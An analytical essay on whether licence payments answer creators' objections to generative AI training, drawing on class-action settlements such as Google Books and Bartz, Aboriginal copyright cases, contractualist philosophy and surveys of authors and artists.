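Economists have priced shared losses in roughly this way before. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, a team led by the economist Richard Carson asked American households whether they would vote for a plan to prevent another such spill, at various costs to themselves. Most of the people they asked would never visit that coast. The median household was willing to pay about $30, or $2.8 billion for the whole country.

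A survey about cultural variety would be much harder to design. Carson's team could show people photographs of the coast and tell them how many birds had died. Researchers asking about cultural variety would have to explain what it means for the similarity of petitions to rise from 0.240 to 0.296, and nobody knows what a change of that size is worth to a reader. They would also have to estimate how varied culture would have been without AI, and subtract AI's benefits, such as the better stories that less creative writers produced in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

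The answer would also depend on how the question is worded. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to keep it, so researchers would have to decide whether readers are entitled to a varied culture or have to pay for one. They would also have to ask soon, because someone who has grown up with only pop-flavoured ghazals may not miss the other kind, though even then they couldn't ask people who are not yet born.

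Even a good estimate would not settle who should get the money. Exxon agreed to pay $900 million to settle the governments' civil claims over the spill. Most of the money went into restoring the coast, protecting habitat and studying the damage, and households were not paid the $30 they had been willing to pay.

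## Does an objection made for a group survive payments to some of its members?

Suppose an association of 500 illustrators publicly objects to an image generator, and 120 of its members then license their pictures to the developer. The developer will probably reply that almost a quarter of the people the association represents have accepted payment.

Whether paying some members answers the association's objection depends on what it was objecting to. The association might have been combining its members' individual complaints, defending something that illustrators and readers share, announcing a decision its members had made together, or stating a principle about how developers should treat people like them.

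### Five hundred separate complaints

In the simplest case, an association submits 500 members' separate complaints that the developer copied their pictures without asking. A member who licenses her pictures waives only her own complaint. If each complaint is worth $3,000 and 120 members license their pictures, the total falls from $1.5 million to $1.14 million, but the other 380 complaints are as strong as before.

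A payment also settles only the complaint it was for. The settlement in *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* releases past claims only, and no claims about what AI models produce, according to the official notice to authors. An author who accepted a payment over a pirated copy of her novel could still sue if a chatbot later reproduced a chapter of it. An illustrator might license her pictures for training and still object if the developer advertised imitations under her name.

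But this kind of objection can disappear while most members are still unhappy. If the developer throws out its model and trains a new one on only the 120 licensors' pictures, it is no longer using the other 380 members' work. Those 380 can still complain about the earlier copying. They may lose just as many commissions to the new model, but that is a complaint about competition and needs a different argument.

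### Something no member can sell

The association might instead be defending a varied tradition of picture-book illustration. If that tradition is a shared good, the 120 members who licensed their work could not sell any part of it, so the whole objection would stand even if all 500 members signed.

The illustrators' association can't waive the objection, even by a unanimous vote of its members. Families who read picture books also have an interest in the tradition, and they can object whether or not the illustrators do.

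The licences may still weaken the association as a defender of the tradition. If its chair has just received $5,000 from the developer, readers might prefer to hear from someone else. The effect on the tradition also depends on what the licensors do next. It loses nothing if the 120 illustrators keep drawing as before, but it loses all of them if they use the money to retire, even though none of them gave up anyone's claim to the tradition.

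### A decision the members made together

Suppose the association's rules let a two-thirds vote commit every member to refuse AI licences for two years, and 350 of the 500 vote to do so. The refusal then belongs to the association, much as a strike belongs to a union. The 120 members who sign licences have broken an agreement with their colleagues, but only another vote can end it.

The licences that some members signed may still be valid, because each member owns her pictures whatever she has promised the others. The association's main complaint would be against those members. It might also have one against the developer, if the developer knew about the members' agreement and persuaded them to break it. This assumes that competition law allows the agreement, and for self-employed illustrators it often would not.

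Few professional associations have such rules. Most offer advice, insurance and lobbying, and an illustrator who joins for the insurance has not authorised anyone to give up or enforce her rights. When several authors' associations sued a group of university libraries for scanning books, the Second Circuit (2014), a federal appeals court in New York, held that some of them could not sue on their members' behalf. American copyright law lets owners sue, but an owner can't simply nominate an association to do it for her. Some foreign associations stayed in the case because their own countries' laws gave them exclusive rights to enforce members' copyrights. An association therefore holds its members' claims only if it has acquired them by contract or by statute.

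### A principle about how to treat people

The association may be saying that nobody should build a product out of people's work and use it to replace them without asking first. Whether that principle is correct does not depend on how many members sign licences or refuse them.

Payment can affect whether the developer has broken the principle. This principle requires the developer to ask, so if it asked the 120 members and they agreed, it has treated them properly. It may still have wronged the other 380.

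Some principles apply regardless of consent. A minimum wage covers even someone who would gladly work for less, partly because other workers would then have to accept lower pay too. The association could argue for a similar rule on licences, under which no developer may pay an illustrator less than the income she is likely to lose to its product. If a generator will cost each illustrator $20,000 in commissions, all 120 licences at $5,000 would breach the rule, and the developer could not cite them as evidence that it had done nothing wrong.

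The association would have to argue for such a rule, since neither the number of its supporters nor the number of the developer's licensors can show whether the rule is justified.

### Authors who wanted opposite things

Courts face a related problem whenever a few people propose to settle a dispute on behalf of many. The best-known example in publishing began in 2004, when several large research libraries agreed to let Google copy their collections. Google went on to scan more than 12 million books, millions of them still in copyright. Authors and publishers sued in 2005 because Google was showing short extracts in its search results without permission.

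The settlement they proposed covered far more than extracts. Google would pay at least $60 for each book it had already scanned, and could sell access to whole out-of-print books unless the rights holders told it to stop. Rights holders would receive 63 per cent of the revenue.

Judge Chin (2011), in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, refused to approve the settlement, mainly because the parties could not use a lawsuit about search extracts to set up a future business selling whole books. He also found that the negotiators had not adequately represented some copyright owners. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, had written to him on behalf of academic authors. She argued that academics want as many people as possible to have access to knowledge, whereas the Authors Guild and the publishers' association were "institutionally committed to maximizing profits". Many academics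 wanted books with no traceable owner to be free for anyone to use, but the settlement would have given Google control of them.

Owners who never came forward also had their own interests. Google and the plaintiffs had little reason to look for them, since any owner they found might withdraw a book. The plaintiffs replied that in every class action some people fail to respond. Chin pointed out that those people ordinarily lose only a claim for past damage, whereas here Google would have gained a license to use their books in future. He suggested that the parties rewrite the deal to cover only owners who chose to join it.

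A payment that completely satisfied the Guild would not have addressed the academics' objection, because they were not complaining that Google paid too little. The Guild therefore could not waive that objection for them. The illustrators could be divided in the same way. Of the 380 who have not signed, 100 might be holding out for a higher fee, 200 might want no training at all, and 80 might be happy for anyone to use their pictures as long as the model is free to the public. No single change to the offer would then satisfy all 380.

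Protecting people who did not want the settlement meant that those who did were not paid, including authors who would have been content with $60 a book. The parties never agreed on another settlement covering the whole class, and Google later won the authors' case on fair use.

### Writers whose claims paid for other people's

Five months after Chin's ruling, the appeals court in New York rejected another settlement because some writers had no proper chance to contest how the negotiators had divided the money. Publishers had put freelancers' newspaper and magazine articles into electronic databases without asking them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that this infringed copyright, and the publishers then offered to settle for up to $18 million, including legal costs.

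According to *Second Circuit* (Dowd, 2011), the payment for an article depended on whether and when the writer had registered its copyright. Articles registered early enough to qualify for statutory damages earned up to $1,500 each, those registered later at least $150, and unregistered ones between $5 and $60. If the total exceeded $18 million, the writers of unregistered articles would bear the whole excess until their payments reached zero. For example, if they were due $3 million of a $19 million total, they would lose a third of their money and the other writers would lose nothing.

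The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *In re Literary Works in Elec. Databases Litig* (2011) reports that ten writers objected to a settlement and that the court overturned its approval because the named plaintiffs had not adequately represented everyone. Judge John Walker explained that the writers all wanted the largest possible total, but "their interests diverge as to the distribution of that recovery" (Insurance Journal, 2011).

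The court accepted that weaker legal claims might deserve smaller payments. But it could not tell whether the discount was fair, because nobody had bargained only for the writers with unregistered work. It saw no reason to make those writers bear the extra risk, since the low rates already reflected the weakness of their claims.

In Freelance Rights' *Appellate Court* (2012), Irv Muchnick, who led the objectors, counts claims for about 8,000 registered articles and 304,000 unregistered ones, and says the publishers would not have settled unless the deal covered both. While the settlement awaited approval, the parties also agreed to move many articles from the $150 rate to the $1,500 rate without adding money to the fund. Muchnick estimates that this raised the named plaintiffs' own claims from around $160,000 to more than $1 million. He opposed the settlement and calls these figures estimates,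 but they show why a court might not let well-paid members accept a deal on behalf of badly paid ones.

If the 120 illustrators who signed are the best known and have the most valuable archives, their acceptance is poor evidence that the same offer is fair to the rest.

The ruling could make settlements harder to reach. The Laboratorium's *Google Books Settlement, 2008-2011* (2011), a post on a legal blog, lists further conflicts among the rights holders in the Google case, such as those between American and foreign owners and between writers of whole books and writers of short pieces. The post argues that if every such group needed its own lawyers, nobody could afford to negotiate, let alone reach agreement. One of the three appeal judges in the freelancers' case dissented and would have let the settlement cover everyone.

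Writers who bargain separately may not change the price much either. Under the revised terms that Bucher (2014) describes, an unregistered article earned between $5 and $70. Writers could settle their past claims and refuse to license future use, but they then received only 65 per cent of the normal payment.

### A painting and its clan

A group can also have a claim over a work that one member owns outright. In 1978 the Aboriginal artist John Bulun Bulun painted *Magpie Geese and Water Lilies at the Waterhole* with the permission of senior members of his people, the Ganalbingu of northern Australia. The painting contains sacred knowledge about the waterhole from which the Ganalbingu believe his ancestors emerged. He sold the painting and kept the money, as their custom allowed.

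A textile company later imported about 7,600 metres of fabric that copied much of the design, and had sold more than half of it by the time he sued in 1996. The company admitted infringement and agreed to a permanent ban on further copying. George Milpurrurru, the most senior Ganalbingu person, continued with a separate claim that the clan also had an ownership interest in the copyright.

Witnesses told the Federal Court of Australia that Bulun Bulun could probably let a publisher print the painting in an art book without consulting the other traditional owners, but that mass production required "total consensus" among them.

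Justice von Doussa dismissed the clan's claim on 3 September 1998 because Australian law gives copyright in a painting to its author, and only Bulun Bulun had painted the work. But the judge held that Bulun Bulun was a fiduciary, meaning someone who must use a power in other people's interests. He must not exploit the painting in ways that broke Ganalbingu law, and he had to take reasonable action against anyone who copied it unlawfully. He had taken that action by suing, so the clan needed nothing more from the court. If he had refused, the clan could have gone to court itself.

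Bulun Bulun was therefore free to sell the painting and keep the money, but he still owed duties to the clan. If the textile company had paid him for a licence, it would have had the owner's permission but would not have answered the clan's objection.

In an earlier case, a member of a community, Terry Yumbulul, did license the design of a ceremonial pole, which the Reserve Bank of Australia then used on a $10 note. His community said he had exceeded his authority, and he told the court he had not fully understood the licence. The licence stood, although AustLII's *Copyright and other protections* reports the judge's view that copyright law did not adequately recognise communities' claims over works that are "essentially communal in origin".

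The Bulun Bulun ruling has limits as a precedent. The textile company took no part in the trial, so only a government minister argued against the clan. The judge's account of what the clan could do if the artist refused to act did not affect the result. The artist's duties also arose because his elders had trusted him with knowledge on certain conditions, and an illustrator who learned from pictures in shops and libraries accepted no such conditions. Members of an association could create similar duties by agreement, for example by building a shared archive that nobody may license alone.

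### Were the 120 not free to sign?

A defender of the licensors could say that they own their pictures and need nobody's permission to license them. On this view, an association that keeps objecting after they have signed treats them as either gullible or disloyal.

The 120 members who signed were free to license their own pictures, unless they had promised not to. That freedom let them waive their own complaints but not anyone else's, so the other 380 can go on objecting without asking them. A member who voted for a joint refusal freely promised not to sign, and her colleagues may have turned down $5,000 each because they relied on that promise.

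The argument from freedom is much stronger against some of the remedies the association might ask for than against others. The licensors lose nothing if the developer removes the 380 non-licensors' pictures. But if a court takes the model off the market, they may lose fees they chose to accept, and the association would need more than its own members' complaints to justify that.

Google used an argument like this when the authors' lawsuit resumed. It said the plaintiffs could not represent the many authors who benefited from its book search, and produced a survey in which 58 per cent of published authors approved of the scanning. Chin let the plaintiffs represent the class anyway, reasoning that those who wanted a remedy for infringement were not disqualified because some members were willing to go without one. The Second Circuit set his decision aside in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2013).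 It said Google's argument might have some force, but told Chin to decide first whether the scanning was fair use, since that could make it unnecessary to decide whether the plaintiffs could represent the class.

### Spokespeople nobody elected

The association may not speak for many illustrators even if all 500 members agree. In a country with 20,000 illustrators, they are 2.5 per cent of the profession, and people who join such associations probably care more than most about issues like AI. A survey of 400 randomly chosen illustrators would be better evidence of the profession's opinion than a unanimous vote of the members.

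Rival associations can also claim to speak for the same people. The Authors Guild negotiated the Google deal, but SFWA and the American Society of Journalists and Authors filed a joint objection to it (SFWA, 2022).

Yet some of the most effective objectors in these cases had no mandate from the group. Nobody had elected Samuelson to represent every academic, and only ten freelancers defeated a settlement that covered thousands. They succeeded by showing that the negotiators' interests conflicted with those of other class members, and such a conflict can exist even if few people point it out.

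It is reasonable to require less authority of someone who objects on a group's behalf than of someone who waives the group's claims. Illustrators who disagree with an unelected critic of a deal can ignore her and sign, but they may never get back rights that an unelected negotiator gives up. Chin's treatment of the numbers in the Google case fits this. The plaintiffs pointed out that only a few hundred owners had written to object, out of a class of hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions. But about 6,800 had opted out, which Chin called extremely high, even though that would be less than 1% of a class of one million.

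The difference matters less when an objection would stop everyone from signing. A critic who asks for a ban is also deciding for other people, and should have to show either that many of them agree or that she has a good argument that doesn't depend on their agreement.

### Do only individuals have reasons?

Some philosophers would deny that an association can have an objection beyond those of its members. The most influential version of this view is in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. A reason for rejecting a principle has to concern the principle's effects on individuals, taken one at a time. Parfit calls this requirement the Individualist Restriction in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*.

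In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Rescuing him from an hour of severe pain would interrupt a football match that a great many people are watching. If we added up the viewers' pleasure, we might have to leave Jones in pain. Scanlon thinks we should compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and no viewer has one nearly as strong.

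Under the restriction, the association cannot combine 380 small complaints into one large one. But the developer also cannot answer a woman who refused a licence by pointing to the 120 people who signed, because her complaint would be the same if none had. The developer cannot outweigh her loss by adding up the few dollars saved by each of a million users either. On Scanlon's view, an objection therefore survives if it is based on separate complaints or on a principle about how developers should treat each illustrator. An objection based on a broken joint refusal also survives, since every member who kept the agreement can complain that a colleague broke a promise to her.

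Objections about shared goods are weaker under Scanlon's theory. If picture books become slightly more alike, a million readers may each have a slight complaint, but Scanlon does not let them add their complaints together. One author who could never publish her book without cheap pictures might have a stronger claim than any single reader. Readers also can't appeal to the value of the tradition in itself, because Scanlon excludes impersonal values as grounds for rejecting a principle. He accepts that we can have strong reasons to protect such things, but not that we owe it to one another to do so.

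Parfit thinks both restrictions should be dropped. In one of his examples, Jack and a million other people are 25 and will die at 30 unless doctors treat them. The doctors can give Jack 40 more years, or give Jack and everyone else five more years each. Jack would lose 35 years under the second treatment, while each of the others would lose only five under the first, so Scanlon's restriction favours Jack. Parfit calls that conclusion clearly false, and thinks the second treatment would be better even if there were only about seven other people. He argues that each of them must be able to cite the total benefit, "speaking on behalf of this group".

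This is a convincing case for letting numbers count sometimes. It doesn't show that slight losses add up to a serious complaint, because five years is a great deal to someone who would otherwise die at 30, and Parfit gives extra weight to people who are badly off. His argument gives more support to several hundred illustrators who are losing their livelihoods than to a million readers with slightly duller picture books. To support the readers' complaint, we need Raz's stronger claim that many small interests can together justify a right.

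### How many acceptances are too many?

The number of licences means little without the number of offers. If the developer approached all 500 members, 24 per cent accepted. If it approached only 130, 92 per cent accepted, and the association can't count the other 370 as having refused, because they received no offer.

In *Bartz*, owners claimed payment for 91.3 per cent of the listed works, while Writer Beware cites estimates that average participation in class actions is below 10 per cent. Given that response, nobody could credibly say that authors as a group had turned the money down. But claiming payment did not necessarily mean approving of the settlement, because owners who did nothing lost their legal claims anyway. Even an author who hated the settlement had a reason to take the payment.

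Suppose all 500 of the association's illustrators received an offer. The association can say that most members have refused as long as fewer than 250 have signed. But the number of licences doesn't show whether most members wish the generator did not exist, because an illustrator can sign for her own advantage while wishing that nobody could. A secret ballot would be better evidence. If 300 members voted against the generator, including 40 who had signed licences, the association could truthfully say that 60 per cent of its members object.

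Under the association's rules, renewing the joint refusal after two years would take 334 votes out of 500, so 167 opponents could end it. The 120 licensors would need only 47 colleagues to vote with them.

People could still defend the picture-book tradition or argue for a principle, however many members accepted payment. But if all 500 members signed, the association could no longer claim to speak for illustrators who had refused. If 499 signed, the last member could not claim to speak for the others, but their signatures would not waive her complaint.

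## Does taking or refusing money show what an objection was about?

Suppose an illustrator campaigns against an image generator for a year, then accepts $5,000 from its developer and stops campaigning. Her critics will say she only wanted to be paid. If she had turned the money down, her supporters would have called her principled. Both sides judge whether an objection is principled by whether the objector will drop it for money.

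Taking or refusing money doesn't reliably show what an objection was about. People can refuse money for reasons unrelated to principle, and they can accept it without changing their minds. A refusal is still some evidence of principle, because it means giving up money, while anyone can claim to have principles.

Five illustrators might refuse a developer's offer of $5,000 to train an AI product on their pictures, each for a different reason. The first expects to lose $20,000 in commissions and would gladly sign for $25,000. The second's publisher owns her pictures and would keep the fee. The third worries about her students, who would get nothing however much the developer paid her. The fourth would take $5,000 but thinks she can get $8,000 by holding out. Only the fifth believes that nobody should build such a product from her pictures at any price.

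Accepting money is just as hard to interpret. An illustrator may sign a licensing deal because her rent is due, or because she expects to lose commissions to the generator whether she signs or not. Some creators sign because a company they depend on wants them to. In a survey by the Australian Society of Authors, a few members said they had felt pressure from their publisher to opt in to an AI licensing deal.

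### When the offer creates the objection

The best-known evidence that offering people money can make them less willing to accept something comes from Switzerland. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 people living near a proposed nuclear-waste store whether they would accept it in their community. About 155 said yes. When the interviewers asked again, adding that the Swiss parliament would pay every resident, only about 75 said yes.

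Support had therefore fallen from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent. In another survey, of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent, according to *Crowding-out* (2013), a Solving for Pattern blog post about the study. Offers went as high as $8,700 per person, but the amount made no difference. When interviewers raised their offer to people who had refused, only one person changed their answer.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee published these results in 1997 and explained them as "crowding out". In their account, many residents had at first seen the store as a burden that somebody had to bear for the country, but the payment made accepting it look like a sale, which they did not want to make.

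At least 80 of the people who refused the money had agreed to the store minutes earlier without payment. The offer of money created their objection, so their refusal did not reveal a principled objection they already held.

Other explanations are possible. People may take a payment as a sign that the store is more dangerous than they had thought, although Frey and Oberholzer-Gee looked for this and found little evidence of it. Schnedler and Vanberg (2014) propose that people who would do something for free sometimes refuse once money is offered, because agreeing too readily would show that they would accept a low payment. Raising the offer doesn't rule this out, since a resident who refuses and is immediately offered more has learned that refusing can lead to a higher offer.

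The design also has weaknesses. The same people answered both questions, so they could see that only the money had changed, and some may have wanted to show the interviewer that money would not change their minds. The offer was also hypothetical. In 1994 voters in Wolfenschiessen, the village chosen for the store, approved a real proposal that included yearly payments to the village, though the canton later blocked the project.

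American surveys about nuclear waste did not find the same collapse in support. *Incentives and the Siting of Radioactive Waste Facilities* describes limited evidence from rural Wisconsin in 1980 that incentives might increase support and reduce opposition. In *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990), Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and found that offering an annual payment did not significantly reduce opposition. Nevadans' willingness to accept the site depended mostly on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run it safely. Paying current residents addresses neither concern. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested strict federal standards and local control over how the site operated.

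Payment therefore doesn't always crowd out other motives, but if it does so even sometimes, a person's response to an offer is an unreliable guide to what they thought before receiving it.

### A billion dollars for a sacred place

Some people say that no benefit, however large, would make them give something up. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how such people respond to offers. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, and asked them to react to hypothetical peace deals.

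The researchers first separated people who merely opposed a compromise from those who ruled it out whatever their people might gain. They called the second group moral absolutists. It included 46 per cent of the settlers, who thought it was never permissible to give up part of the Land of Israel, and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees, who took an absolute view of their right to return.

Each participant then saw one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In the settlers' first version, Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank and there would be two states. In the second, the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the third, there was no payment, but the Palestinians would instead give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

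The extra benefit reduced anger and support for violent resistance among people who were not absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. The same thing happened when the benefit was a life free of war and terrorism instead of money, so the insult seems to have come from offering compensation of any kind for the land.

A sacrifice by the other side worked better. When Israel offered a symbolic concession, the odds that an absolutist Palestinian student would react with intense anger and disgust fell by almost half. For example, if a third of the students would have reacted that way without the concession, about a fifth would have done so with it. People did not think the concession made the deal more likely to succeed, so its practical value can't explain the change.

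These results suggest that people who say "not at any price" often mean it, since a bigger offer should have tempted anyone who was only bargaining. Even so, their opposition could soften. The evidence is limited because the deals were hypothetical, and Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, which are not the same as rejecting a deal. The participants also lived in a violent conflict over land and holy places, and few authors feel as strongly about licensing their back catalogue.

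### The money the Sioux have not touched

The Sioux tribes have refused compensation for the Black Hills of South Dakota for more than forty years. An 1868 treaty with the United States guaranteed them an area that included the hills, but the government seized the hills and their gold in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the tribes were owed compensation, and the award came to about $105 million, according to Fortune (2024). The government has held the money in trust since the tribes refused it.

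Nobody outside the government and the tribes knows the fund's exact balance. PBS NewsHour's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* (2011) put it at $1.3 billion. Nauman (2025), in *Black Hills still not for sale, Oglala Sioux Tribe rejects FOIA request*, reports that people believe the fund holds more than $1 billion and that the tribe opposed a journalist's attempt to make the balance public. Weaver, in an undated introduction in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, gives a figure of more than $2 billion. That is plausible, because $1.3 billion growing at 3 per cent a year from 2011 would have reached about $2 billion by 2026.

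This is about as strong as evidence from a refusal can be. The Pine Ridge reservation had unemployment above 80 per cent when PBS NewsHour visited, so the money would have made a great difference. Tribal leaders most often explain the refusal by saying that the hills are sacred and were never for sale, and that taking the money would amount to selling them.

But the leaders also gave other reasons. They said the award was a fraction of what the gold, timber and minerals had been worth, and that it was based on old land values. Lionel Bordeaux, a university president on the nearby Rosebud Reservation, thought individual payments would be gone within two weeks. Theresa Two Bulls, a former president of the Oglala Sioux Tribe, feared that accepting would end the government's obligations under the treaty. So the same refusal combined a moral objection with a complaint about the price, a doubt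 about paying individuals and a legal worry.

Tribal members also disagree about the money. Two Bulls was saddened that some wanted it, and PBS NewsHour mentioned polls in which younger Sioux were more willing to accept it. Tribal governments refused the money, and their refusal doesn't show what each member would choose.

The most revealing evidence is a proposal by Edward Charging Elk, a member of the Rosebud tribe, that the government return 1.3 million acres, relabel the fund as back rent and pay about $7 million a year in future rent. The tribes could then take the money they had always refused, because accepting it as rent would confirm that they owned the land. Congress has not enacted such a plan, so nobody knows whether the tribes would have agreed to it. But they have kept asking for land. In 2026 all nine tribes in South Dakota backed the drafting of a bill to return federal land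 in the hills, according to NDN Collective's *All Nine South Dakota Tribes Pass Resolutions Supporting Developing Legislation*. The draft leaves the treaty claims unsettled, so the tribes could recover land without giving up anything in exchange.

### What authors and artists say they would accept

*Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct survey of whether creators would refuse AI training on their work at any price. It covered 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors, most of them writers, in late 2024. Ninety-one per cent thought it unfair to train AI on creators' work without paying them. But 79 per cent would not allow training on their existing works even if they were paid, and 77 per cent said the same of future works.

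At least 70 per cent must therefore have said both that using their work without payment is unfair and that payment would not make it acceptable to them. Someone who heard only the first answer could easily assume that a fee would resolve the objection.

Of the fifth or so who would allow training on existing works, about three-quarters wanted money. Half of those who wanted payment would have accepted less than $1,000 a work, while 4 per cent wanted more than $100,000.

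Liang and colleagues think that if the objection were purely commercial, more authors would have agreed to license their older works or accepted higher payments. The point about older works is fair, but the one about higher payments is weaker because the survey gives minimum prices only for people who were already willing. It did not test whether the 79 per cent would still refuse a large offer, such as $50,000 a book. The sample may also over-represent people with strong feelings, since members chose whether to answer.

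A much larger British survey, of 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) in 2024, seems to show the opposite. About 81 per cent would welcome a collective licence for AI, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. Members also set conditions for the use of their work, with 96 per cent wanting fair pay, 91 per cent wanting to give permission and 87 per cent wanting credit.

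British and Australian writers probably don't differ as much as the survey results do. Part of the gap may come from the questions. A writer who hopes AI companies will leave her books alone may still welcome a licence if she thinks they will use the books anyway. The samples also differ, since people join ALCS to collect money when others copy their work. ALCS's *A Brave New World* says the society has secured such payments for writers for 47 years, so ALCS has an interest in finding that writers want licences.

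Academics look more like the British writers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025) reports answers from more than 850 academic book authors. Most did not oppose generative AI but wanted consent, attribution and compensation before anyone used their work.

Visual artists gave more varied answers when they could choose between kinds of payment. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports what 252 artists considered fair. About 35 per cent chose money, mostly as a share of revenue. Another 22 per cent wanted no compensation as long as nobody used their work for profit, and 20 per cent would donate it freely. Ten per cent rejected every option.

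Refusing money does not always show that an artist objects to training itself. Artists who want no pay and no commercial use would turn down $5,000 or even $50,000 from a company, but they would let a university train a free, non-commercial model on their pictures for nothing.

Only 9 per cent of the artists chose a flat fee, although the *Bartz* authors received a single payment. Writers seem to agree. In the Authors Guild's *AG AI Survey Reveals Authors Overwhelmingly Want Consent and Compensation*, 8 per cent thought a one-time fee would be enough, while 35 per cent wanted an annual fee for as long as the model was in use. 78 per cent would not license their work unless the AI company could block certain prompts, such as requests to imitate them.

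### Changing one thing at a time

These surveys suggest that changing one term of the offer at a time, and seeing which change alters the objector's answer, would be a better test than whether she takes the money. The terms could include whom the developer pays, how much it pays, and what it does with the work. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, took a similar approach in interviews with 20 artists, writers and programmers, treating consent, credit and compensation as separate demands. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that creators' consent depends on how their work would be used, so a single yes or no can't capture it.

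A researcher should divide people into groups at random and make each group only one of the offers. Someone who receives all the offers may learn to hold out for the next one, as the Swiss residents may have done.

Suppose 1,000 illustrators have publishers that own their pictures but have promised not to license them without the illustrator's agreement. The researcher makes one of five offers to each of 200 illustrators:

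| Offer | Number who accept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 to the publisher | 40 | 20% |
| $2,000 to the illustrator | 60 | 30% |
| $10,000 to the publisher | 44 | 22% |
| $2,000 to the publisher, and the generator refuses requests to imitate the illustrator | 120 | 60% |
| $10,000 to the illustrator | 130 | 65% |

Raising the fee alone persuades hardly anyone, but this doesn't show that the illustrators don't care about money, because the extra $8,000 goes to their publishers. When the illustrators receive it themselves, acceptance rises from 30 to 65 per cent, so the amount matters a great deal when it goes to them. The researcher therefore needs the last offer, which changes both the fee and who receives it.

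Blocking imitations raises acceptance by 40 percentage points without a larger fee, so many of these illustrators objected mainly to what the generator would do to them rather than to the licence itself. A developer that had only offered publishers more money would have thought the illustrators impossible to satisfy.

Bargaining could still distort the answers, since an illustrator might say no hoping the developer would hear of it and offer more. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak described a partial remedy in 1964. Each illustrator writes down the lowest fee she would accept, and the researcher then draws a real fee at random. If the fee is at least as high as her figure, she signs and receives it. If not, there is no deal. Suppose she would accept $8,000 but writes $12,000. The higher figure can't raise the fee, and if the draw is $10,000, she misses a deal she wanted. The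 method works less well if she expects developers to use her answer in later negotiations.

The researcher needs a different test for people who accept, since an illustrator may sign only because she thinks the generator will be built anyway. The researcher could tell some groups that the developer will abandon the generator unless most illustrators agree, and tell others that the developer will build it regardless. If far fewer people accept in the first case, many of those who sign in the second do so because they think they can't stop it.

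### What the better test still cannot show

In the table, 35 per cent of illustrators refuse even $10,000 paid directly to them. They may all object at any price, or some might accept $50,000 and others might want a remedy the researcher never thought of, such as limiting the generator to use in schools. A researcher can add more offers but can't test every possible one.

A very large offer can also change what the money is for. An illustrator who refuses $5,000 on principle might accept $1 million because it would pay to train fifty students as illustrators. If her principle was that the trade must have a future, she has acted on it by taking the money. Another illustrator might accept the same $1 million to pay for her child's medical treatment and still believe the deal is wrong.

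Comparing the groups also gives only averages. If 60 per cent accept with the extra term and 20 per cent accept without it, the term persuades about 40 in every 100 illustrators, but nobody can tell which of those who signed would otherwise have refused. Asking one illustrator about every version of the offer might reveal more about her, but it would also give her new reasons to bargain or take offence.

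An objector's motive also doesn't settle whether she is right. A cyclist who stops complaining about a stolen bicycle once the thief pays for it was looking after his own interests, but the theft was still wrong. An illustrator who would refuse any payment may still be wrong that a developer needs her permission to train a model on her published pictures. If an objector was speaking for a group, taking the money settles only her own complaint.

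## What could reach the people and goods that licence fees miss?

A larger licence fee does not help a session musician who owns no recordings, or a student who has not made any yet. Some critics of AI companies want to strengthen creators' copyright anyway. Craig (2025) argues in *The AI-Copyright Trap* that this would harm many of the artists who ask for it. Other remedies are meant to help people directly, through funds, contracts, grants or rules about AI products.

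### The case against more copyright

Craig, a Canadian law professor, thinks people fall into the trap by assuming that anything valuable must have an owner, that copying is wrong in itself, or that copyright pays artists. Copyright has always left ideas and styles free for anyone to use, because later artists need them. And many artists sign their rights over to publishers and labels, which keep most of the money and pass on the rest.

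Like other critics of licensing, Craig expects it to favour the richest AI companies and large rights holders in dominant cultures, while artists get very small payments and still have to compete with generative AI.

Craig adds that creators have become poorer over the decades while copyright expanded. That doesn't prove that copyright failed them, since piracy and streaming lowered prices in the same period and weaker laws might have left them poorer still. Her point about ownership is harder to answer. If a translator has sold her rights for a flat fee, making those rights more valuable helps the buyer.

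*Consent and Compensation* (Pasquale and Sun, 2024) defends giving copyright owners both control and payment. An owner who documented that an AI system had infringed her copyright could make the developer remove her works from its database. Owners who neither opted out nor signed a licence would share a levy on AI companies. If a $5 million levy were divided equally among the nearly 200,000 books in one training collection, each book would receive about $25. A $50 million levy would provide about $250 a book. If the levy were 5 per cent of revenue, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would owe $500 million.

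Pasquale and Sun argue that taking money from companies that use work without permission is worthwhile even if each owner receives little, because it discourages the practice and reduces the companies' power. Craig objects that they leave open whether authors or copyright owners would control the right to refuse, which largely decides who benefits. Pasquale and Sun reply in part that a creator who plans to sell her copyright can expect a better price if the copyright is worth more. A bestselling novelist may well get a better price, but a beginner who has to accept a standard contract may not.

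The levy also would not address competition from licensed models, because a developer that had licensed all its training data would owe nothing. In the earlier example of 1,000 illustrators, the 800 who lost commissions without signing a licence would therefore receive nothing from it.

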